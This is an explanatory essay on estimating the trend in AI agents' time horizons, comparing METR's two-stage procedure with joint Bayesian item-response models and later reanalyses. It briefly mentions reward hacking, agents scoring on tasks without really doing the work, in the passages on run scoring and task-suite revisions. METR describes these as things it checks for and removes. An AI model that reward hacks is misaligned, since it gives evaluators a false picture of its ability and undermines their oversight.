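# Two-stage and joint estimation of the trend in AI agents' time horizons

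## Time horizons and the data behind the trend

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human needs for the task. "Agent" here means an AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. The horizons in between lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so they double at a roughly constant interval.

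That interval, the doubling time, matters more than any single horizon because forecasts depend on it. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the whole trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a central date of mid-2029. Extrapolating only from the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. In a later note on the limits of the measure, one of the paper's main authors at METR counted the slope of the long-run trend among its most important numbers and gave much less weight to the exact horizon of any particular model.

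A two-hour time horizon refers to the difficulty of tasks that take humans two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times are for someone like a new hire or a freelance contractor, who knows the field but has never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried some repair jobs from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter.

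### From one task to a success curve

In munge_data, one of METR's tasks, the solver writes a Python script to convert data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. Kwa and colleagues list the task at 56 minutes. For most tasks, METR obtains this time by paying professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to work as fast as they can under the same instructions as the agents. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. Two hypothetical successes in 40 and 78 minutes would give 56 minutes. The ordinary average would be 59 minutes, and across METR's tasks it would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean. When METR has no reliable human completion, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

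The agents then attempt the task several times, each from scratch, within a limit on time and on the amount of text they may process. Every run is scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks are naturally scored this way, and for tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. Human reviewers also check runs flagged as possible reward hacks, in which an agent gets the score without really doing the work. The final data for munge_data are a human time and a count, say 5 passes in 8 runs.

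The next step puts all the tasks together. Write t for a task's human time in minutes and x for its logarithm to base 2, so that x goes up by 1 whenever the human time doubles; for munge_data x is about 5.8. METR assumes that an AI model's chance of success falls with x along an S-shaped logistic curve. In terms of log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the curve is a straight line:

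log-odds of success = β(h − x)

Here h is the AI model's time horizon, in the same base-2 units as x, and β is the slope of its curve. A task as long as the horizon has x = h, so the log-odds are zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of human time beyond that lowers the log-odds by β. An AI model with a large β therefore completes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer, while one with a small β has a mix of successes and failures over a wide range of task lengths.

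Suppose that a fit to some AI model's results comes out as log-odds = 3.6 − 0.6x. The curve slope is 0.6. The line reaches zero at x = 6, and 2 to the power 6 is 64, so the horizon is 64 minutes. The rest of the curve follows:

| Human time | x | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |
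| 17 hours 4 minutes | 10 | −2.4 | 8% |

The same line gives horizons at other success rates. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which this AI model reaches at x = 3.7, or about 13 minutes. That is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real AI models, with 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

### From horizons to a doubling time

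Once each AI model has a horizon, the trend is a line fitted to the values of h against release date. Because h is in base-2 units, the slope of this line, the trend slope b, is the number of times the horizon doubles in a year. It is different from the curve slope β, which concerns one AI model and tasks of different lengths. The doubling time in months is 12/b. A trend slope of 3 means the horizon doubles every 4 months, or grows eightfold in a year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, which is a trend slope of about 1.76.

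Small differences in doubling time add up quickly. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one requires about 3.4 doublings, which take two years at 7 months each and a little under fourteen months at 4 months each.

### Item response theory

The form of the success curve comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score tests. In a common version, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly are a(θ − d), where θ is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates people whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below. All three are estimated from the answers. A question is hard if able people get it wrong, so nobody has to specify its difficulty beforehand.

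In METR's curve, the horizon h corresponds to ability and x to difficulty. The slope β corresponds to discrimination, but it is a property of the AI model rather than the question. Kwa and colleagues note that they depart further from item response theory by measuring difficulty in human time rather than estimating it from the agents' results. This lets them state ability in minutes, but it assumes that two tasks with the same human time are equally hard for an AI model, and they often aren't. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeds at around a third, always fails at another third, and is inconsistent only on the rest. Equal ratios of human time may not mean equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to 26 AI models on METR's tasks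 and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Treating task difficulties as random effects is a standard way to let tasks differ without estimating each difficulty independently. A random effect is a quantity treated as a draw from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, whose spread is estimated from the data. The difficulty of munge_data might be x + u, where u is the task's deviation from what its human time predicts. The typical size of these deviations across all tasks is σ, the task scatter. If tasks of equal length are mostly similar in difficulty, the estimate of σ is small, and a couple of surprising failures on munge_data barely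 change its u. If their difficulties vary widely, σ is large and the results affect u more. AI models can also have random effects. Their horizons are then treated as draws around a trend line, which lets release dates enter the same set of equations as the tasks.

### METR's tasks and where they run out

The first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, whose software tasks take a human between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, because AI models from before 2023 could do little beyond such tasks. Kwa and colleagues gathered over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR groups related tasks into families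 and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate the fit. A family of four, for example, counts as two tasks.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, faulty scoring or opportunities for reward hacking.

| | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
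| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, with timed human completions | 6 | 5 |
| Runs per agent and task | about 8 | 6 |
| AI models with a horizon at the release of 1.1 | 33 | 14 |

The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number of them with measured human completion times fell by one. The human times for the other 26 are estimates. A consistent error in those estimates would shift the recent end of the trend but not the early part. However, when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in human times, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation it tried.

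The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. With the old horizons filled in for AI models from before 2023, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days under version 1.1. For AI models released since 2023, it dropped from 165 days to 131. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The sets of AI models behind the two figures also differ somewhat.

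A horizon is easiest to estimate when there are many tasks on both sides of it, and the AI model passes most of the shorter ones and fails most of the longer ones. For the strongest AI models, too few tasks are longer than the horizon. Version 1.1 helped at first. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, with a horizon of 320 minutes and an interval from 170 to 729. Within weeks, a METR (2026) progress report described the new suite as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of the next release, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but did not take the figure literally. Details of the fitting also began to affect the estimates noticeably. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that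 keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, had lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less.

On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview prompted the notice. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by the news site The Decoder, gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and adds that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. With so few long tasks, one or two results can change the estimate by hours.

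METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended work that calls for judgment. One open-ended task was to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-made designs useful. Growth continues on the ordinary tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year. The 16-hour ceiling is therefore a limit of version 1.1, the suite of 228 tasks that Fithian reanalysed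 in October.

Two procedures turn results like these into a trend. The two-stage procedure, which METR uses, fits a horizon for each AI model and then regresses the logarithm of the horizons on release date. The joint procedure estimates the tasks' difficulties, the AI models' abilities and the trend over time in a single statistical model. An intermediate procedure pools the tasks and AI models but adds the release dates only at the end. The two main procedures differ in how they carry uncertainty about tasks and runs into the trend and in how they treat AI models whose horizons the data constrain poorly. They may also give different doubling times.

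## The case for fitting each AI model first

METR's two-stage procedure needs four inputs: the human time of every task, the family it belongs to, the result of every run, and the date on which each AI model came out. The steps are:

1. For each AI model and task, compute S, the share of runs that passed.
2. Give each task the weight w = 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family.
3. Taking one AI model at a time, find the h and β that maximize the sum, over all tasks, of w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]. Here p is the success rate that the curve predicts for the task.
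4. Keep the AI models that were at the frontier when they came out.
5. Fit a straight line to their values of h against release date by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared vertical distances from the line. The trend slope is b and the doubling time is 12/b months.
6. Redraw the task families, tasks and runs at random, repeat the fits and the line, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the doubling times is the confidence interval.

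The sum in step 3 is a weighted log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve gives more probability to the AI model's results. The AI model passed 5 of its 8 runs on munge_data, so S is 0.625. The example curve from earlier (log-odds = 3.6 − 0.6x) predicts a success rate of 53% on this task. Before weighting, the task contributes 0.625 log 0.53 + 0.375 log 0.47, or −0.68. A curve that predicted exactly 62.5% would only raise this to −0.66, so munge_data has little effect on this fit. A task with a predicted success rate of 99% that the AI model fails every time contributes −4.6, which is why surprising failures on easy tasks affect the curve a lot.

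Each term in the sum involves only one AI model, so the fits are completely separate, as METR notes in a March 2026 review of its modelling assumptions. The square root in step 2 is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. Leaving out the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

Step 4 makes the trend track the best AI available at each date rather than the average release. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier AI models and four close to the frontier, and dated each one from its first public announcement. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so they ran the closest substitutes OpenAI offered and kept the original dates. If an AI model counts as frontier because its estimated horizon beat the earlier ones, models whose horizons were overestimated by chance are more likely to be included in the trend line than those whose horizons were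 underestimated.

To illustrate step 5, suppose four AI models came out a year apart, with horizons of 4, 8, 64 and 256 minutes, so that h is 2, 3, 6 and 8. The least-squares line rises by 2.1 doublings a year, which is a doubling time of 5.7 months. If the last horizon were twice as long, the slope would be 2.4 and the doubling time 5 months. Doubling the third horizon instead would raise the slope only to 2.2. An AI model's influence on the slope depends on how far its release date is from the average date, not on how precisely METR measured its horizon.

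The task bootstrap in step 6 resamples at three levels. Version 1.1 has 79 task families, so each redraw picks 79 with replacement, and a family can appear more than once or not at all. METR then resamples the tasks in each chosen family and the runs on each task in the same way, and recomputes the weights every time. The resulting interval reflects chance variation in which tasks and runs are drawn, for a fixed list of AI models.

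### The published doubling times

The current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper gives a doubling time of 207 days. In January 2026, METR published new figures based on more recent AI models and compared the two task suites.

| AI models in the line | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Trend slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frontier, 2019 to early 2025 | First | 207 days | 166–240 | 1.8 |
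| Frontier, 2019 to late 2025 | First | 196 days | 162–223 | 1.9 |
| Frontier, 2019 to late 2025 | 1.1, with three older horizons | 196 days | not given | 1.9 |
| Frontier since 2023 | First | 165 days | 129–211 | 2.2 |
| Frontier since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 2.8 |
| Frontier since 2024 | First | 109 days | not given | 3.4 |
| Frontier since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | not given | 4.1 |

The agreement between the two figures of 196 days is less impressive than it seems, because both lines use the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These are the three earliest points, and they strongly influence the slope because they are far from the average date.

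The two estimates of the doubling time since 2023 aren't independent either, because the task suites overlap heavily. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs in common, and warns against treating the two data releases as replications. METR points out that the newer estimate, 131 days, is inside the older interval of 129 to 211. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and a fall of 34 days is more surprising when two-thirds of the tasks are the same. The estimate in METR's data file has changed very little since then. Metavert, which read the file in October 2026, reports 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158, after the regularization mistake was corrected.

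The 89-day figure is the fastest and least certain. It has no published interval and is based on about two years of releases. Kwa and colleagues already had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it contained only seven frontier AI models.

### METR's reasons for not using standard item response theory

Kwa and colleagues defend their procedure in an appendix that compares it with standard item response theory. They argue that the procedure makes an AI model's horizon independent of which other models METR tests, gives that horizon directly in human time, and has fewer parameters.

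In standard item response theory, one AI model's ability score can change because of another's results. If a new AI model fails many tasks that the others passed, those tasks look harder, and the others may get more credit for having passed them. With METR's procedure, the new results don't change any earlier model's horizon. This suits a public chart that METR updates one release at a time, since readers would reasonably wonder why GPT-5's horizon had changed if nobody had run it again.

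But horizons can change a great deal for other reasons. Between the first version of METR's task suite and version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the revised tasks and to noise in the runs. Adding one AI model to a pooled fit of 20 or 30 would probably have changed the horizons much less. Separately fitted horizons also aren't independent measurements, because all the AI models attempt the same tasks. If those tasks are easy for their length, every horizon is too long. The trend also still depends on which AI models METR tests, since each new frontier release adds a point to the line.

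METR's horizons, which are expressed in human time, are much easier to interpret than ability scores on an arbitrary scale. Few people would know what to make of a rise from 1.3 to 1.9 in such a score. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a capabilities index of this kind, which can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't need human times for their questions.

However, estimating the AI models together can still make use of human time. In the reanalysis mentioned earlier, Nguyen and Fithian fit several statistical models that pool all the AI models and still report horizons in minutes. The simplest is METR's own curve with a single value of β for all the AI models. In the more elaborate ones, a fitted function converts human time into difficulty for AI, and the inverse of that function converts an AI model's ability into a horizon. METR avoids this extra step, which isn't difficult, by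 assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, METR's horizons matched the rescaled ability scores more closely than they matched the new horizons. METR's figures may therefore be closer to ability scores expressed in minutes than they appear.

Standard item response theory estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty and discrimination for each task. With the 16 AI models and 170 tasks of the original study, that is 356 parameters. METR's method estimates an h and a β for each AI model, or 32 parameters. Estimating many parameters from few AI models tends to give noisy results, which is a good reason not to estimate every task's difficulty and discrimination freely.

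Having few parameters is a weaker reason for fitting each AI model separately, because a pooled fit can have even fewer. A fit with one curve slope shared by all 16 AI models would have 17 parameters. METR tested a shared slope in its March review, along with about ten other changes to the curve. For each AI model, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the results on the missing ones. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both measures of error. METR had also tried pulling the separate slopes towards their average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models, leaving out a fifth of the families at a time, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures.

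The choice makes a large difference for the strongest AI models. METR's separate fit gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, while a common slope gives about 8.4 hours, based on the March review's figures. The separate slope is sensitive to occasional failures on very short tasks, which flatten the curve and lengthen the estimated horizon. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

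Estimating a common slope requires fitting the AI models together, which makes each model's horizon depend a little on the other models' results. METR's preference for fewer parameters therefore conflicts with its preference for horizons that don't depend on other AI models. The predictions on missing families are a reason to give up some of that independence.

METR also has practical reasons for keeping its method simple. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that it hadn't replaced the logistic curve with a more flexible one because it wanted a method that people could easily understand, and it had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. A slower method would also be inconvenient, since reproducing the results takes around 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap. This last reason is weak now that others have fitted more complicated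 statistical models to the same data. The shortage of tasks is a better reason, but it depends on whether the AI models share the extra parameters. Nguyen and Fithian's single flexible curve for all the AI models beat the common slope, while METR's separate flexible curves for each one did not.

Kwa and colleagues also note that leaving standard item response theory means giving up its tools for designing tests, which show how much one would learn from each task about an AI model at a given level of ability. Those tools would be useful to an organization that has too few long tasks and pays people to spend a day or more on each one.

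### A line that the horizons did not assume

Another argument for the two-stage procedure is that it estimates every horizon h before it uses release dates, which first appear in steps 4 and 5. The earlier steps therefore allow horizons to jump, stall or fall over time. For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian accept that the exponential growth is "entirely empirical", although they disagree with METR about the shape of the success curve.

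In a joint model that includes a straight trend, an AI model with few informative results gets a horizon near the trend line, because the line is the best available guess. A plot of those horizons will therefore look straighter than the results alone would justify. To test whether growth is exponential, it is better to start with horizons estimated without assuming it is.

METR's plot is strong evidence that time horizons have grown rapidly over several orders of magnitude, but its straightness is weaker evidence for a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues report that the line explains at least 96% of the variance in log horizons, while linear and hyperbolic growth fit poorly. However, the horizons range from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, nearly 12 doublings, and almost any steady increase over such a range would give a high percentage. If the horizons were spread evenly over those doublings,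 the remaining 4% would still allow a typical deviation of about two-thirds of a doubling, or a factor of 1.6, which is enough for the trend to bend. There are signs of a bend, since o3 was significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006) and the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 are much shorter than the one for the whole period.

Separating the stages makes this sort of check easy. Anyone with a table of horizons and dates can refit the line to the last two years or compare it with a curve. Kwa and colleagues also replaced release dates with estimated training dates. Separately, they replaced the 50% horizons with 80% horizons, which gave a doubling time of 204 days. This second check is not fully independent, since both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers.

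A procedure that pools the AI models and tasks but leaves out the dates also estimates horizons without assuming a trend. The argument is therefore a reason not to use dates when estimating horizons, but it doesn't require fitting each AI model separately.

### What the separate stages lose

Kwa and colleagues concede that their procedure loses some information when it reduces human attempts to a single time for each task, runs to horizons, and horizons to a trend. They also concede that end-to-end methods could use the data more efficiently.

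Discarding information about the human times seems to have little effect on the doubling time. The fit treats each task's human time as one exact number, whether it comes from one successful attempt or four, and ignores failed attempts. METR's March review estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the trend estimate, doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons were more sensitive. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

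Giving each AI model its own curve probably loses more, because the fit cannot use the other AI models' results on the same task. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each AI model's success rate on a task was above or below what the task's length predicted. Between pairs of AI models, these deviations had an average correlation of 0.38. So if a dozen AI models all fail a supposedly easy one-hour task, the task is probably hard for AI, and a thirteenth model's failure shouldn't count for much. But METR's fit treats it as a failure on an ordinary one-hour task. The March review lists a separate difficulty for each task among the changes METR had not yet made, and includes a guess that such changes would be unlikely to move horizons outside their current intervals. Those intervals are so wide that a horizon could move a lot and still stay inside its interval.

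The last stage fits the trend by ordinary least squares, which treats every estimated horizon as equally precise. Kwa and colleagues found that weighted least squares, which can give some points more influence than others, made little difference to the line, but they checked this when the longest horizon was under two hours and the suite still had plenty of harder tasks. The top of o3's interval on version 1.1 is 2.7 times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4.6, on Metavert's figures, the top is more than 11 times the bottom.

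## The case for one model of all AI models, tasks and dates

A joint model estimates the horizons, the difficulty of each task and the slope of the trend together, in a single fit to the runs. Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon could be 5 hours or 60, therefore has less influence on the trend than an AI model whose horizon the data determine more precisely.

The simplest version starts from METR's success curve and lets each task be harder or easier for AI than its length suggests. For AI model m and task i,

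log-odds of success = β(h_m − x_i − ε_i)

The new term ε_i is the task's deviation, in doublings of human time. The example AI model from earlier has a curve slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 64 minutes. If ε is zero for munge_data, the 56-minute task, the AI model's predicted success rate is 53%. If ε is 1.5, munge_data is as hard as an ordinary task of 2 hours 38 minutes, and the prediction falls to 31%. The deviation is the same for every AI model, so all their results on munge_data help to estimate it. The AI models also share one curve slope β, and this version best predicted results on missing task families.

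Without some limit on the deviations, human time would drop out of the equations. A change in ε_i could cancel any change in x_i, and the horizons would no longer mean anything in minutes. The next line therefore makes the deviations draws from a bell curve centered on zero, whose spread is the task scatter σ:

ε_i ~ N(0, σ²)

METR's procedure amounts to fixing σ at zero, whereas here the fit estimates it. The trend comes next:

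h_m = h₀ + b·date_m + u_m

This looks like the regression in METR's second stage, with dates in years. But h_m is now an unknown horizon rather than a number from an earlier fit. In the four-point example of that regression, the AI model with an 8-minute horizon was 0.7 doublings below the line. Least squares cannot tell whether this AI model was really worse than the trend or just had an unlucky set of tasks. In the joint model, u_m is only the real gap. How much of the 0.7 goes into u_m depends on how informative the AI model's runs are and on how far AI models usually are from the trend. The last line describes that distance, the trend scatter τ:

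u_m ~ N(0, τ²)

If τ were zero, every AI model would be exactly on the line, and two AI models released on the same day would be equally capable. Each of the thousands of runs would then be direct evidence about the line, and b would seem far more certain than it is. With τ included, more runs of the same AI models make the estimates of their horizons more precise, but the trend is still estimated from only a dozen or two AI models.

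The analyst still has to decide whether to include every release or, like METR, only the frontier.

### Sampling and reading the posterior

A Bayesian fit also needs a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for β, σ, h₀, b and τ before seeing the results. The posterior is a probability distribution over all the unknowns at once. It is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the deviations ε and u and by the probability of the actual passes and failures. With 228 tasks and 15 AI models, there are 248 unknowns, far too many to calculate the posterior at every combination of values.

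Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, instead draws a sample of combinations from the posterior, usually by a method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method treats each combination as the position of a ball on a surface that is lower where combinations are more probable. The program gives the ball a random push, follows it for a while, records where it is and pushes it again. A sequence of these steps is a chain. Analysts start several chains in different places, discard the early "warm-up" steps and check that the chains agree. *DTVEM-RE* (2026), which uses Stan to analyze repeated measurements of individual people, uses typical settings of four chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 recorded draws. Its main check is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be no higher than 1.01.

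Each draw is a full set of values for everything in the equations. Three invented draws might include:

| Average ε of the longest tasks | Horizon of the newest AI model | Trend slope b | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 7 hours | 2.6 | 4.6 months |
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 2.8 | 4.3 months |
| 1.2 | 15 hours | 3.1 | 3.9 months |

In draws where the longest tasks are harder than their length suggests, passing them implies a longer horizon for the newest AI model, which makes the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time is the median over thousands of draws, and the 95% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5%. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about how hard the long tasks are, without a separate calculation.

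### Moss's reanalysis

In February 2026, Jonas Moss published a joint model of METR's data on the forum LessWrong. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used the results from version 1.1 of the task suite, with GPT-5.2 as the newest AI model. The equations keep ability and difficulty on their own scale, as in standard item response theory, and then connect them to human time and release date:

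log-odds of success = a_i(θ_m − d_i)

d_i = k₀ + k·x_i + v_i

θ_m = g₀ + g·date_m + w_m

Here θ_m is the AI model's ability, d_i is the task's difficulty and a_i is its discrimination. Each doubling of human time adds k to the average difficulty, and v_i is the task's deviation from that average. Ability rises by g a year, and w_m is the AI model's deviation from that trend. Both v_i and w_m are random effects. Dates are measured from September 2024, the average release date. Moss ran four chains in Stan with 1,000 draws after warm-up and published the code.

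Moss's statistical model is the simple joint model with a separate discrimination for each task. The horizon h is the human time at which average difficulty equals ability, so h = (θ − k₀)/k. If every task had the same discrimination a, substituting this into the first equation would give log-odds of ak(h − x − v/k). The curve slope β would then be ak, the deviation ε would be v/k, and the trend slope b would be g/k.

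Ability rises by g a year and difficulty rises by k with each doubling of human time, so the horizon doubles g/k times a year, or once every 12k/g months. Moss estimates the typical size of v at 1.51 and calculates that a deviation of this size makes a task as hard as one 4.7 times as long. That is 2.2 doublings, so k must be about 0.68. With Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, ability therefore rises by about 1.9 a year. The units of ability are arbitrary, but they don't affect the doubling time, because doubling every value on the scale would double both g and k and leave their ratio unchanged.

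Letting discrimination vary by task is standard, and results from other benchmarks support it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the same two-parameter formula to eight safety benchmarks, counting safe responses as correct answers. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. METR's tasks could easily be similar, since a task with one obscure trap separates AI models less cleanly than one that gets steadily harder. But 228 discriminations are a lot to estimate from about 15 AI models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* handles the same shortage of test-takers with a prior that discourages extreme values.

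The assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time is more doubtful. Moss plotted the tasks' deviations against human time and saw little curvature, apart from a group of very short tasks that were easier than expected. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, also found a nearly straight relationship, with human time explaining 81% of the variance in difficulty on METR's first suite. However, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve that is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If they are right, the horizon would move through that range very quickly as ability rose steadily, and Moss's straight line would spread that jump over the whole trend.

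### What a single fit adds

Moss notes in passing that METR's second stage doesn't account for the uncertainty in the first, which METR handles with the bootstrap instead. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes METR's regression as treating the estimated horizons as ground truth. This is true of the fitted line but not of METR's confidence interval, because each bootstrap repetition reruns both stages. The bootstrap can show how much the line moves when the tasks change. But in every repetition, least squares still gives a badly measured horizon as much weight as a precise one with the same release date, whereas the joint model gives it less.

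Moss's main criticism is that METR doesn't model differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which Moss says makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. Whatever the effect on those horizons, equally long tasks are clearly not equally hard. If only length mattered, an AI model would often pass a task on some runs and fail it on others. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that METR's curve with a shared slope implies all passes or all failures for about 60% of pairs of AI model and task. The actual figure is 83%. Differences in difficulty explain some of this gap, because an AI model passes every run of a task that is very easy for its length and fails every run of one that is very hard.

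Some AI models are also unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and neither the simple joint model nor Moss's has a term for this. Given an AI model's ability and a task's difficulty, the equations treat repeated runs as independent. Six failures in a row at munge_data therefore count as six independent pieces of evidence, even if the AI model fails each time for the same reason. This makes the intervals too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian fix this by adding a correlation between runs of the same AI model on the same task, which would work in a joint model too.

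A single posterior is also convenient for estimating several quantities. Moss uses the same draws for the doubling time, horizons at 80% success and the dates when the trend would reach a horizon of one month. Given the joint model's equations and priors, the probability that the doubling time is under four months is the share of draws with a doubling time that short. Each draw includes both a current horizon and a slope, so forecasts account for how the two are related. Combining separate intervals for them would require an assumption about that relationship.

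### The choice of priors

Moss let two coding assistants, Codex and Claude Code, choose the priors and found the results reasonable. Moss didn't do a sensitivity analysis by refitting the model with other priors, but didn't expect the choice of priors to matter much with so much data.

The priors probably have little effect on the straight trend, and that matters more than who chose them. Moss's 95% interval for the doubling time is 3.7 to 5.1 months, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.23 doublings a year for the trend slope. A prior for that slope with a standard deviation of one doubling a year would move the estimate only about 5% of the way from the value based on the data alone to the center of the prior. A prior would have to be very narrow, or centered on an absurd value, to change the doubling time much.

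The defense that there is a lot of data is weaker for the trend scatter and the shape of the trend. There are about 1,400 runs per AI model but only about 15 AI models, and more runs can't make up for having so few models. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was essentially the same as the prior, so a forecast from this version would only have reflected the prior.

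Refitting with priors half as wide and twice as wide would settle most of this. Simulations would also help with the scatter. *DTVEM-RE* generates 30 artificial datasets at each of four known levels of variation between people and tests whether the fit recovers the right level. Doing the same with 15 artificial AI models would show how well one can estimate τ from so few.

### Human times as exact numbers

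Moss treats every human time as exact, as METR does, and warns that this makes all the credible intervals too narrow. A joint model can include the error in these times with one more line. *Bayesian measurement error model*, a section of Stan's manual, recommends treating the true values as missing data. The success curve then uses a task's true log time, and the recorded x_i is that value plus an error.

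METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March review discussed earlier, reports errors that are typically about 1.1 doublings, in the units of these equations, for a single successful human attempt and 1.5 for an expert's estimate. Averaging several attempts reduces the first figure.

Ignoring the errors in experts' time estimates exaggerates the differences in difficulty between tasks. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied to Moss that a single figure for task scatter includes the noise in those estimates. Moss's scatter is equivalent to 2.2 doublings of task length. For a task whose length an expert estimated, removing an error of 1.5 doublings would leave about 1.6. A typical deviation would then make a task as hard as one 3 times as long, rather than 4.7 times.

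The doubling time should change much less. Random errors in human times flatten the fitted relationship between length and difficulty, which makes k too small and the doubling time, 12k/g, too short. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, so the errors are small compared with the real differences. If the log times were spread evenly over that range and all of them were expert estimates, k would be about 10% too low. Only 29% of the tasks rely on estimates, so the bias is probably closer to 4%. This rough calculation assumes that the errors are random, so it doesn't account for the possibility that experts consistently overestimate the longest tasks. Still, it is consistent with the small effect ErnestScribbler found.

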